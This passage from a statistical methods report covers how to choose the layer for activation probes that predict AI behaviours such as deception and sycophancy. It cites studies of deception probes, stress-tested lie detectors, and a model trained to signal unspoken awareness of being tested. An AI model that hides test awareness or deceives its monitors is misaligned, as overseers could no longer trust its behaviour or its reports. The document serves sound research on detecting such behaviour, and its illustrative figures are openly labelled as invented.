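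That is reassuring for someone who has to break a tie, but only on the easy task. Hai and Li also mixed in neutral sentences with random labels, so that only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group. The last layer was then never the best, and the best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second. Layers that tie on clean examples can therefore differ when the signal is diluted, as it usually will be in real transcripts.

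Near-ties cause the same problem as exact ties. The 80 held-out pairs contain 160 statements, so the difference between 0.99 at layer 14 and 0.98 at layers 12, 16 and 19 is only one or two statements. Something similar happened in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which fits a probe to a base model and applies it unchanged to versions trained further. For one base model, the best layer on held-out data was 29, where the probe was 90.4% accurate. On a second computing cluster, the same rule gave layer 28 for a copy of that model, with 90.8% accuracy. The paper kept layer 29 for every run of that kind.

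Suppose the analyst counts every layer within 0.01 of the best as tied, and the tied layers are 12 through 19. The table shows what different rules would have produced with the invented figures.

| Rule | Layer | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 14 | 0.34 |
| Earliest tied layer | 12 | 0.31 |
| Middle of the tied layers | 16 | 0.29 |
| Average score over the tied layers | 12 to 19 | about 0.36 |
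| Half of the model's depth | 16 | 0.29 |
| A quarter of the model's depth | 8 | 0.21 |

The figure for the average uses the four tied layers with known correlations and assumes that their scores correlate with one another at 0.9. Each rule gives an unbiased estimate for the probe it selects, but the estimates range from 0.21, which would not be significant at the 5% level, to 0.36, which clearly would be. An analyst who computes all six estimates and reports the highest is again using behaviour outcomes to choose the probe.

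Taking the earliest layer is the easiest rule to state and check. But that layer sits at the edge of the plateau, so it might fall outside on a slightly different dataset. The choice also depends on how finely one measures. Bajwa and Poesio found layers 12 and 13 tied at exactly 1.000 for deception and took 12, but layer 11 scored at least 0.996, so a small tolerance would have led them to choose an earlier layer.

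The middle of the plateau is safer in this respect, because the neighbouring layers on both sides also do well. But the analyst first has to define the plateau, which adds the width of the tolerance to the numbers that must be fixed in advance.

Using a contiguous band of layers avoids relying on a single layer, and averaging over the band reduces noise that the layers do not share. Zhou took the eight layers with the highest validation scores out of 28 and kept the longest run of at least three consecutive layers among them, which was layers 22 to 24. Probe scores need a common scale before they are averaged, and the concept data can supply one. A long band can also include layers where the probe performs poorly.

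Reading at a fixed relative depth, such as halfway through the model, requires no concept labels and leaves almost nothing to adjust. Hai and Li used the middle layer as their default. But good depths do not seem to transfer well between concepts or models. In one model, Bajwa and Poesio's rule selected layers at 37.5% of the depth for deception, 59.4% for sycophancy and 62.5% for high-stakes situations. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, applied one rule to the same 17 concepts in three models, with three candidate layers in each. The rule selected the deepest candidate in Llama-3.1-8B, a layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B and one about halfway through Mistral-7B. A fixed relative depth is therefore a sensible fallback only when there are too few concept labels to compare layers.

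Better still, harder concept data can reduce the number of ties. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, the separation for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8 and the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.984. An analyst could also compare layers by their estimated separation, which keeps rising after AUROC has reached its ceiling. The estimate must be cross-fitted, meaning that the two halves of the calculation use different parts of the data. With 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true separation, the estimate was 3.24 without cross-fitting and 0.50 with it. Across the 24 combinations, cross-fitted separation had a rank correlation of 0.85 with performance on the diluted data. That comparison was between models and attributes, so it is only suggestive about layers within one model.

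Some researchers would not choose the most accurate layer even without a tie. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that the residual stream keeps information long after a layer has added it, so a probe may be accurate at a later layer only because the concept is still present there. The paper instead uses the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply, on the reasoning that the model is building the concept there. Like choosing the most accurate layer, this rule uses no behaviour outcomes.

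### How recent studies fixed their layers

The simplest practice is to choose the layer on the data that trained the probe, as Bajwa and Poesio did. They used five-fold cross-validation, kept matched pairs in the same fold, and note that a choice made this way cannot bias the evaluation sets. They report that two earlier studies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 layers also compared layers using probes from the logistic-regression family. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who built deception probes at the research organisation Apollo, used layer 22. McKenzie and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31, which had the best cross-validated accuracy on their training set. Bajwa and Poesio used the same high-stakes training data, but with a smaller model, a difference-of-means probe and AUROC instead of accuracy. They chose a layer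 62.5% of the way through their model, much deeper than the 38.75% in McKenzie and colleagues' study.

The weak results at Bajwa and Poesio's blind layers are a point in favour of the method. Three of the five deception probes at layer 12 scored 1.000 on held-out examples from the training distribution, but the best of them scored 0.706 on transcripts in which a character has a reason to lie and may or may not do so. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 on those transcripts with the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio think scale is the likely reason for the gap. A better layer might have closed some of it, but if they had used those transcripts to find that layer, their figure would no longer have been comparable with one from a blind layer.

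Agarwal faced a different risk of circularity, because his benchmark compares 19 ways of pooling tokens and choosing a layer with one of them might favour that method. He chose each model's layer on the training data using the plain average over tokens, the simplest method in the comparison. He later checked the other candidate layers, and the rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.961 and 0.990.

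*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* goes further and takes the labels from another model. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises that someone is testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They wanted to know if existing methods could predict the sign from activations. For each of ten probes at each of 11 token positions, they chose the layer using a judge's labels on held-out reasoning by the original model, which had never learned to use the sign. For a second method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, they used the same layers as an earlier paper, 24 to 58.

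The same study also shows that choosing only the layer blind to behaviour can offer limited protection. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks at its best token position, but the researchers used the outcomes to identify both the probe and the position. They also tested an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, and openly chose the best of its 18 readouts by median AUROC on the benchmarks, which was 0.632. Without the oracle's training, the same readout scored 0.362, but the best of the 18 scored 0.580. Choosing the best readout separately for the trained and untrained models therefore reduced the apparent benefit of training from 0.270 to 0.052.

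Zhou's choice of layers was even further removed from behaviour. He tested whether adding a "fear" direction to a vision-language model's activations would make it more likely to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. He chose the layers using photographs of people and scenes, after removing images that resembled disasters and checking that no photograph matched one in the building dataset. He then froze the selected settings and stored a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) before running the building test. Adding the direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. Zhou tested an intervention rather than scoring a probe against behaviour, but he kept the data separate as the equation at the start of this section requires.

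*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) is the fullest example of registering a layer in advance. Ni and Zou asked language models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?", then had several scripted peers insist on a wrong answer. When a model gave in, they used the Jacobian lens to check whether its activations still represented the unstated intermediate fact, Spain. Their score is the share of cases where that fact was among the lens's top 100 words, minus the share for an unrelated control. They reserved 30% of the intermediate facts for development and, for each model, committed a file with the layers and hypotheses before running any of that model's tests.

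Ni and Zou's original rule, written for Qwen3.5-4B, kept every layer before the last where the score was at least 0.5 when the model answered alone and correctly. It selected layers 23 to 30. For Qwen3.6-27B it selected only layer 62 of 64, where an older method, the logit lens, worked equally well, so they could not make the comparison they wanted between it and the Jacobian lens. They therefore wrote a second rule, which required the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens by at least 0.25 in dialogues where the peers agreed with the model. It selected layers 52 to 55. They used development data to write this rule before the test run for that model, and they kept the old file. Neither rule used cases in which a model had given in.

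Results were reported under both rules. The change made almost no difference in Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 0.85 under the original rule and 0.82 under the new one. When Qwen3.6-27B gave in, it scored 0.22 in the registered layers and 0.73 at layer 62. Both scores support the finding that the model still represents the fact, but the second is more than three times the first. The advantage of the Jacobian lens was 0.22 under the new rule and only 0.06 under the original one, with an interval that includes zero. Registration kept the test data out of the choice of rule, but the results still depended on that choice.

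The main practical danger of a fixed layer is that a null result is hard to interpret, and Ni and Zou also ran into this problem. In an earlier design, they tried to read the model's preferred multiple-choice letter at a layer fixed in advance. As a check, they told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The method ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, even though they knew the model preferred a different letter from the one it reported. Running a positive control like this first can show that a layer is unsuitable without using any outcomes from the main test.

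### How blindness is lost

Behaviour outcomes most commonly leak into the choice of layer through pilot runs, because analysts see these as preparation. An analyst who tests the code on ten of the 60 scenarios, and happens to print the correlation at a few layers, has seen behaviour outcomes. Using separate scenarios for the pilot removes the inflation, but a layer chosen on their outcomes is still not strictly blind. Wu and Shi's pilot was of this kind to the extent that its results guided the choice of layer. To test only the code, the analyst can shuffle the behaviour scores first.

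A subtler leak occurs when one judge supplies both sets of labels. Suppose a language model labels the concept statements as honest or deceptive, later scores the 60 scenarios, and tends to call long, hedged answers deceptive. The layer whose probe best tracks length and hedging will score highest on the held-out statements, and its scores will correlate with the behaviour scores for the same reason. More scenarios would not help, because the correlation with the judge's scores is real but may not reflect deception. The evaluation-awareness study avoids this problem. A judge labelled the original model's reasoning, but the outcome was whether a section sign appeared, which a text search can check.

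The choice can also depend on outcomes from someone else's study. Reading layer 22 because an earlier paper did so is blind if that layer was chosen on unrelated data. But if it was chosen for its results on a public benchmark, and the analyst now tests the same model on the same benchmark, the new result is subject to the same selection optimism.

Suppose the analyst gets a disappointing result of 0.34, decides that the tie-break was unlucky, tries the middle of the plateau, and then perhaps changes the pooling. Each step has a reasonable justification, but the analyst takes it because of the results on the scenarios. With 60 scenarios, reporting the higher-scoring of two equally good probes adds about 0.07 on average if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if the errors are related.

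Sometimes the rule fails, and insisting on it would be silly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, and both were weak or near chance on most evaluations. For those two probes, the paper instead uses a selection based on role-play, which gives layers 22 and 36, and reports the early-layer results as controls. The later layers were not better on every evaluation. Over five evaluations, one probe's AUROC ranged from 0.292 to 0.505 at layer 5 and from 0.000 to 0.956 at layer 36. Reporting both sets of results lets readers judge the replacement. *Honesty Is a Race* also reports results for an alternative layer. For one group of runs, it gives an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 at the layer it had fixed, and mentions in brackets that layer 25 would have given 0.99 to 1.00.

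### What a public timestamp adds

Readers cannot tell from the finished paper whether the analyst chose the layer before seeing any behaviour outcomes. A private note recording the choice of layer 14 may be truthful and still convince no one. If the analyst deposits the note with a registry that dates it and does not allow edits, readers can at least be sure that the choice had been made by that date.

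Hashes and version histories give weaker evidence. A hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but only publishing the hash shows when that was. Ni and Zou's registration files are in a public code repository, which is much better than nothing. However, the dates in a repository's history generally come from the researcher's own computer, and a researcher can rewrite the history before making it public.

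The registration date is only useful if it falls before anyone could have seen the outcomes. In the running example, the analyst should register the layer, the tie-break and the measure before running the 60 scenarios, and keep logs of when they were run. If the scenarios come from an existing benchmark and the results at every layer take only a few minutes to compute, a timestamp proves very little. A researcher could also register several layers separately and later cite only the one that did well, so a registry that makes every entry public offers more protection than one that lets users keep some private.

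## The case for choosing the layer on outcomes with held-out data

The equation that protects blind selection, $E[\hat r_k \mid k] = \rho_k$, does not require blindness. It holds whenever the scenarios that test the probe had no part in choosing layer $k$. An analyst can therefore choose the layer on behaviour outcomes from one set of scenarios, $D$, and test the probe on an independent set, $T$:

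$$E[\hat r^{\,T}_{k(D)} \mid D] = \rho_{k(D)}.$$

The error on $T$ then averages zero, as it does after a blind choice.

Behaviour outcomes are also the most direct evidence of which layer predicts behaviour. In the running example, the four layers that nearly tie on the concept pairs have correlations with deception ranging from 0.29 to 0.46, and a blind analyst must choose among them using a tie-break unrelated to deception.

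In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) split the error of a selection criterion into bias and variance. They argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias, because the criterion only has to peak at the right setting. Concept accuracy can have low variance, since statements are easy to write in large numbers, but it does not measure how well a probe predicts behaviour. The correlation with behaviour does measure this, but it is noisy when scenarios are few, and choosing on a noisy criterion can leave the analyst with a worse probe. In one of their simulations, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier step by step to lower its cross-validated error on 64 examples. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, while the cross-validated error kept falling. A choice among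 32 layers leaves less room for this over-fitting than the continuous tuning of several settings.

Choosing between layers can take fewer scenarios than measuring the chosen probe. Suppose the only candidates are layers 14 and 19, with true correlations of 0.34 and 0.46 and errors that correlate at 0.9. Layer 19 then scores higher about 92% of the time on 20 scenarios and 98% of the time on 40. The layers' shared error mostly cancels in this comparison but remains in the final measurement, which has a standard error of about 0.19 on 20 scenarios and 0.13 on 40. With layers this similar, it is better to choose on 20 scenarios and test on 40 than the reverse.

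Under the same assumptions, the 20–40 split would detect a relation at the 5% level about 83% of the time, compared with about 76% for a blind analyst who tests layer 14 on all 60 scenarios. But if layers 14 and 19 both have a true correlation of 0.34, the split lowers the chance of detection to 58%. Choosing the layer on outcomes therefore helps only if the layers really differ in how well they predict behaviour.

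### A behaviour development set

In the simplest design, the analyst splits the 60 scenarios into a development set and a test set before looking at any outcomes, keeping related scenarios together. The analyst runs all 32 probes on the development set, picks the layer with the highest correlation between probe score and outcome, and uses the same set to choose any sign, offset or threshold. The analyst then freezes the probe and runs it once on the test set. Because the test score comes from one fixed probe, ordinary confidence intervals apply to it.

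Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, used this design to compare image-recognition networks with brain recordings and human similarity judgments. They split every evaluation dataset into a selection part and a reporting part with no images in common and, for the human judgments, no kinds of object in common. For each network and brain region, they chose the layer whose pattern of similarities best matched the brain's on the selection part, then reported that layer's match on the reporting part. This let them compare networks of different depths, each at its best layer, without giving the deeper ones extra chances to score well by luck.

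A researcher can also measure outcomes on the development set while steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it runs. The researcher then chooses the layer where steering changes behaviour most. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers this way for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 28 or 32 layers. Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 questions to build the directions, 300 to choose the layer and 300 to test the result.

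Raj measured behaviour as the probability the model gave to the answer showing it, out of two possible answers. Raj first added each layer's direction with coefficients of +1 and −1 to find the layer where behaviour differed most between the two. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in a window of nine layers around that layer, and chose the layer with the highest total when the largest increase in the behaviour was added to the largest decrease. In a 32-layer model, this search takes more than 100 steered passes over the validation questions for each behaviour.

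With the layer fixed, Raj chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. Raj used a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy to check each coefficient against that limit. Raj then froze the settings, tested them on new questions, and did not choose again if they failed. The changes in behaviour on validation and test questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the settings that worked best on one set generally worked best on the other. However, a rank correlation does not show whether all the effects were smaller on the test questions.

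The benchmark limits held less reliably. On new questions, only 37.5% of the frozen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. A rule that looks for the largest effect within a limit tends to pick settings close to that limit, so a small chance difference on new data can push them over it. Without the separate test, all of these settings would have looked acceptable.

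Steering gives stronger evidence that a direction affects behaviour than a correlation does. But Raj's criterion concerns what happens when someone adds the direction, not how well a probe at that layer predicts unsteered behaviour.

### Nested cross-validation

With only 60 scenarios, setting aside 20 for development takes a third of the data. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the data into folds and testing on each fold in turn after fitting on the others. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to clearly distinguish using cross-validation to choose a model from using it to assess one. Using the same run for both causes problems.

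The lowest cross-validated error found during tuning tends to underestimate the error on new data, as Varma and Simon (2006) show in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Cross-validation estimates how well a training algorithm does on new data, provided that no step of the algorithm uses the left-out fold. Picking the setting with the lowest cross-validated error is itself a training step, and it uses every fold. Varma and Simon tuned classifiers on 40 samples, each with 6,000 features unrelated to the class. After tuning, the cross-validated error of one classifier averaged 37.8%, although its true error was 50%.

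Their solution is to treat the whole process of trying every setting, picking the best and fitting the final classifier as one algorithm, and to cross-validate that. Applied to an outcome-trained probe and the 60 scenarios, the steps are:

1. Divide the scenarios into five outer folds of 12 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 48 into four inner folds of 12.
3. For every layer and penalty, fit the probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth. Rotate until each inner fold has had its turn, and average the four scores.
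4. Take the layer and penalty with the best average, refit the probe on all 48 scenarios, and score it on the 12 set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

The inner loop is necessary because an outcome-trained probe's scores on its own training scenarios are useless for comparing layers.

Plain cross-validation looks similar, but the score it produces still contains selection optimism. The analyst runs five folds for each of the 32 layers and reports the highest of the 32 averages. Every score in those averages comes from scenarios the probe was not fitted on, but the analyst used all 60 scenarios to choose which average to report. Cawley and Talbot found that, on each of 13 benchmark datasets, the error looked lower when the settings were chosen once on all the data than when they were chosen again in each fold.

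*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the nested design to a behaviour probe. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 tried 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 178 of them at the first attempt. The probe predicted whether the model would pass from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco considered layers 29 to 36 of 36 and five penalty strengths, 40 combinations in all. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco chose a combination by five-fold cross-validation within 80% of the tasks and tested it once on the other 20%.

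Di Cicco also gives a table of scores for every layer but calls it descriptive only, because using test scores to pick the best layer would have leaked test data into the choice. The cross-validated AUROC in that table ranges only from 0.873 to 0.878, so the nested selection varied between splits. It chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and one of five other layers in the remaining 13. The average AUROC on the test tasks was 0.881.

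That figure describes the whole procedure of choosing among layers 29 to 36 and then fitting a probe, not the score of a probe at layer 30, which another layer beat in two of the three splits. With layers this similar, choosing from the descriptive table would probably have inflated the result very little, but the nested design removes the need to assume so. The procedure could only choose from the layers tested, and the highest scores were at the shallow end of that range, so a layer before 29 might have scored higher still.

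Di Cicco also checked that the probe was not just responding to prompt length. Length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Removing the linear effect of length from the activations, separately in each split, lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.842. This correction, like the choice of layer, has to be based on the training tasks alone.

### Fold-calibrated cross-validation

A concept-trained probe isn't fitted on any of the scenarios, so the analyst can compare layers directly on each fold's training scenarios, without the inner loop. In each fold, the analyst uses the behaviour outcomes from 48 scenarios to set the layer, sign, offset or threshold, then scores the resulting probe on the other 12. This repeats until every scenario has served once as test data. The design has no established name, so this report calls it fold-calibrated cross-validation.

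| Design | Scenarios that choose the layer | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-validation, best layer reported | All 60 | One layer, with selection optimism |
| Behaviour development set | A separate set, such as 20 | One fixed probe |
| Nested cross-validation | Inner folds within each set of 48 | The whole procedure |
| Fold-calibrated cross-validation | Each set of 48 | The whole procedure |

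Suppose the analyst runs the fold-calibrated design on the running example, again with invented figures. The last column shows how layer 19 would have done on each held-out fold, even where the analyst chose another layer.

| Fold | Layer chosen | Correlation on 48 training scenarios | Correlation on 12 held-out scenarios | Layer 19 on the same 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
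| 2 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The procedure scores 0.37, well below the 0.46 for layer 19 on all 60 scenarios. The difference comes from folds 3 and 5, where the held-out scenarios were the ones that suited layer 19 best. Without them, a neighbouring layer had a higher correlation, so the procedure chose it instead. In fold 4, the held-out scenarios suited layer 19 badly, so it had the highest correlation on the training scenarios by a wide margin but scored 0.03 on the held-out ones.

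Layer 19 came out best in three of the five folds. Choosing it on that basis and averaging its held-out correlations gives 0.46, exactly the figure the procedure was supposed to correct. All five folds were used to choose the layer, so none of them can test it independently.

Cawley and Talbot criticise a similar habit in machine learning. Researchers chose settings on each of the first five versions of a dataset, then tested on all the versions using the median of the five choices. This lowered the reported error on 11 of 13 benchmarks. A bias remained even in simulations with fresh data, where no test example had helped choose the settings. The median of five choices is steadier than the single choice that someone with only one dataset would have to rely on. The habit also biased results most in favour of the least reliable selection methods. Choosing a layer by majority vote would similarly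 hide how often the rule picks a different layer.

### Why fold-calibrated results should stay exploratory

An exploratory analysis allows choices made after seeing the outcomes, while a confirmatory one is fixed beforehand. Fold-calibrated results are usually exploratory, even though each fold holds out its test scenarios.

The correlation of 0.37 averages results from probes at layers 19, 21 and 22, so it describes how this selection rule performs when applied to 48 scenarios like these, not how any one probe performs. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about tests that predict disease from gene activity: the cross-validated error describes the algorithm, not a specific model. *Estimating misclassification error* goes further and advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a single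 classifier that is already trained. The 0.37 therefore doesn't establish whether the layer-19 probe is good enough to deploy.

The uncertainty is also hard to estimate. The five held-out correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20, and dividing by $\sqrt 5$ gives a standard error of 0.09. That would be correct if the folds were independent, but any two of them share 36 of their 48 training scenarios, and each fold's test scenarios help choose the layer in the other four. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validated score is unbiased for every distribution of the data. In practice, the standard error across folds tends to be too small, and *Validating the validation* reports simulations by Varoquaux in which it was considerably so.

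Running more splits does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of tasks. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 around the AUROC of 0.881, based on 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC, applied to 178 passes and 266 failures, gives about ±0.035. The narrower interval mostly reflects how precisely 50 splits estimate the average for these tasks, and results on new tasks would vary more. With the wider interval, the probe would still be far above chance and above the prompt-length baseline, but a comparison with a rival probe at 0.86 would be much less certain.

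In a smaller example, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) perturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which sentence (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*). In one comparison, they chose the probe's layer using data from two random seeds and tested it on the third. They rotated the seeds and chose layer 60 all three times. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent choices would be, because any two rotations share a seed in the data used to choose the layer. Rubin and colleagues warn against treating error bars across such rotations as if they came from three independent experiments.

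#### Pooling scores from different folds

Analysts often pool the held-out scores from all folds and compute one AUROC. This assumes that a score of 2 means the same in every fold. But fold 1 uses layer 19 and fold 3 uses layer 22, so a lie from one can rank below a truthful answer from the other just because the two layers' scores are on different scales.

Random differences of this kind pull the pooled AUROC towards 0.5. An offset fitted in each fold can push it below 0.5. Suppose a worthless probe scores each held-out scenario as the share of lies among the training scenarios. The analyst leaves out one scenario at a time from a set of 20 lies and 40 truthful answers. When a lie is left out, 19 of the remaining 59 scenarios are lies, so the lie scores 0.322. A truthful answer scores 20/59, or 0.339. Every truthful answer therefore outranks every lie, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of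 the 0.5 expected by chance.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found the same effect with ordinary classifiers. When a test fold has more than its share of one class, its training set has less, and most classifiers are influenced by how common each class was in training. On random data, ten-fold cross-validation could produce pooled AUROCs below 0.3. This may also explain why Varma and Simon's nested estimate of error on meaningless data was 54.2%, worse than chance. They attributed this to the slightly smaller training sets, but a larger set would not have helped on meaningless data.

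Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUROC within each fold and averaging the results, which removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise. With four lies and eight truthful answers in each fold, the five folds contain only 160 of the 800 possible lie-truth pairs. Classifiers that only compare distances to the two class means also avoid the bias from class proportions, as does a concept-trained difference-of-means probe if no offset is fitted to the outcomes. Pooling that probe's scores across layers would still be a mistake.

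Parker and colleagues suggest checking for bias by running the whole evaluation many times with shuffled labels. If the average AUROC is clearly above or below 0.5, the pipeline is biased. This check can catch mistakes such as accidentally using the test folds to choose the layer.

#### Related scenarios and repeated revisions

Random folds also work only if the scenarios are unrelated. Suppose the 60 scenarios are 12 situations with five wordings each. Under a random division into five folds, almost every held-out scenario has another wording of the same situation among the training scenarios. A layer that happens to suit one situation then scores well on it both when the analyst chooses the layer and in the test. As with related concept pairs, the analyst should keep all wordings of a situation in one fold. Rubin and colleagues kept all trials with the same passage together in their main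 sweep, and Di Cicco used only one attempt per task.

Grouping the data by situation shows how small the sample really is. With 12 situations, each training part contains nine or ten, so the analyst is choosing among 32 layers using what may be little more than ten independent observations.

Repeated revisions can undermine this design, as they can a blind choice of layer. Suppose the analyst gets 0.37, then 0.41 after changing the pooling, and 0.43 after restricting the search to layers 15 to 25. Each run chooses the layer properly within its folds, but the analyst has chosen between the runs using the outcomes of all 60 scenarios, and a reader of the final script can't tell that it was the third version. Cawley and Talbot describe this happening in a "preliminary study" on all the data, after which the settings retain some information about the examples later used as the test set.

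Rubin and colleagues disclose that they chose the setting for their main result after looking at a wider sweep of layers and strengths. In that setting, the probe was 98.3% accurate early in training, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. Selection could not plausibly produce a gap that large, but it could produce one as small as the difference between 0.37 and 0.43.

### When the result can be confirmatory

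Defenders of outcome-based selection can reply that these problems all come from leaving part of the procedure outside the folds or from analysing the folds badly, not from using outcomes to choose the layer. An analyst can correct both mistakes.

To choose the layer on outcomes with held-out data, the analyst writes the complete pipeline before seeing any outcomes. The pipeline must specify the candidate layers, the tokens, the pooling, the sign and the rule for ties, and it must repeat every choice that depends on outcomes inside each outer fold. Related scenarios stay in the same fold. The analyst computes the correlation or AUROC within each fold and averages the results, so scores from different layers are never ranked together. Preregistration can show that the analyst wrote the pipeline before seeing the outcomes, as it does for a blind choice of layer.

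A permutation test can then give a p-value without a standard error across folds. The analyst shuffles the behaviour scores, reruns the entire pipeline, including the choice of layer in every fold, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. If the scenarios come in groups of equal size, the analyst should swap the scores of whole groups so that related outcomes stay together. For a concept-trained probe, the test takes little computation because the 32 scores for each scenario never change, and 1,000 runs require 160,000 choices and correlations on small sets of numbers.

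A significant result would confirm that the procedure finds probes that predict deception better than chance in scenarios like these. This is a legitimate confirmatory claim, and for some purposes it is more useful than a claim about a single layer. A team that plans to build a new probe for every model it releases cares more about how well its procedure works than about layer 19 of one model. But the claim has no simple confidence interval, because the test only checks whether there is any relation at all.

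Held-out data can also guard against overfitting that nested cross-validation misses. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from survey data collected between birth and age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome, using five outer folds for testing and five inner folds for model selection. Because they repeatedly refined their methods, the nested design alone could not rule out that they had adapted the pipeline to the data. They therefore did all this work on 2,121 of their 4,242 families. After peer review, they plan to fix every modelling decision and run the full procedure once on the other half. Few behaviour-probe studies have enough scenarios to give up half of them, but adding scenarios for a language model is much easier than adding families to a survey.

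### What the final probe still needs

After cross-validation, the analyst normally applies the selection rule once more to all the data and keeps the resulting probe, which in the running example is at layer 19. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction* recommends this step because a model built from all the samples should be the best one available, but notes that no independent data then remain to test it. The 0.37 is a reasonable guess at the layer-19 probe's correlation, but the true value could easily be 0.25 or 0.45.

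Testing the probe requires new scenarios that were not in any fold. The analyst freezes the layer, the weights, the sign and any offset or threshold, then runs the probe once. If the true correlation is 0.37, about 55 new scenarios give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 in either direction takes about 290 scenarios. These numbers assume that the scenarios are unrelated, so new wordings of the original 12 situations would not qualify.

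Testing a probe meant to raise an alarm requires error rates as well as a correlation. The new data must include enough lies to estimate how many the chosen threshold misses, and enough truthful answers to estimate how often it raises a false alarm. If the analyst moves the threshold or changes the layer after seeing these results, the new scenarios become development data, and the revised probe must be tested on another set.

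## The case for showing every layer, and what the curves can mislead about

The third view is that readers should see the probe's correlation with behaviour at every layer. An analyst who chooses one layer, whether on concept pairs or on held-out outcomes, reports one correlation and leaves out the other 31. Plotting all 32 against layer number gives a per-layer curve, and this takes little extra work because the analyst has already fitted the probes.

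Selection optimism arises when someone picks a layer because its score is high. Plotting every layer involves no such pick, so each point is an unbiased estimate for its own layer:

$$E[\hat r_\ell] = \rho_\ell \quad\text{for every } \ell.$$

The bias comes back only when someone quotes the highest point.

A curve also lets readers check more for themselves. The tie-breaking rules in the running example gave correlations from 0.21 to 0.36, and readers can find most of these correlations on the curve. They can also check for cherry-picking. If a paper reports a correlation of 0.34 at layer 14 and its curve reaches 0.46 at layer 19, the analyst evidently didn't choose layer 14 for its correlation.

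Showing every layer also makes it easy to see whether a result depends on one particular layer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had a language-model agent answer each of 100 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several documents. At the fourth step of each run, they saved the activation at the last token for every eighth layer. For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity between runs, which measures how closely two activations point the same way. They then correlated this average with how much the number of steps varied between runs. A negative correlation means that questions with more similar activations across runs also tended to have more similar run lengths. The score here is a similarity between runs rather than the output of a probe, but the curve works the same way. They repeated the experiment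 with two other models.

| Layer | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | +0.47 | +0.49 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| 24 | −0.33 | −0.55 | −0.24 |
| 32 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.22 |
| 40 | −0.35 | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| 48 | −0.33 | −0.62 | |
| 56 | −0.32 | −0.61 | |
| 64 | −0.31 | −0.65 | |
| 72 | −0.32 | −0.64 | |
| 80 | −0.32 | −0.46 | |

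Mehta and Datta use layer 40 as their main layer for Llama. The table shows that any other layer after the embeddings would have given much the same answer. Readers could not have known this from −0.35 alone.

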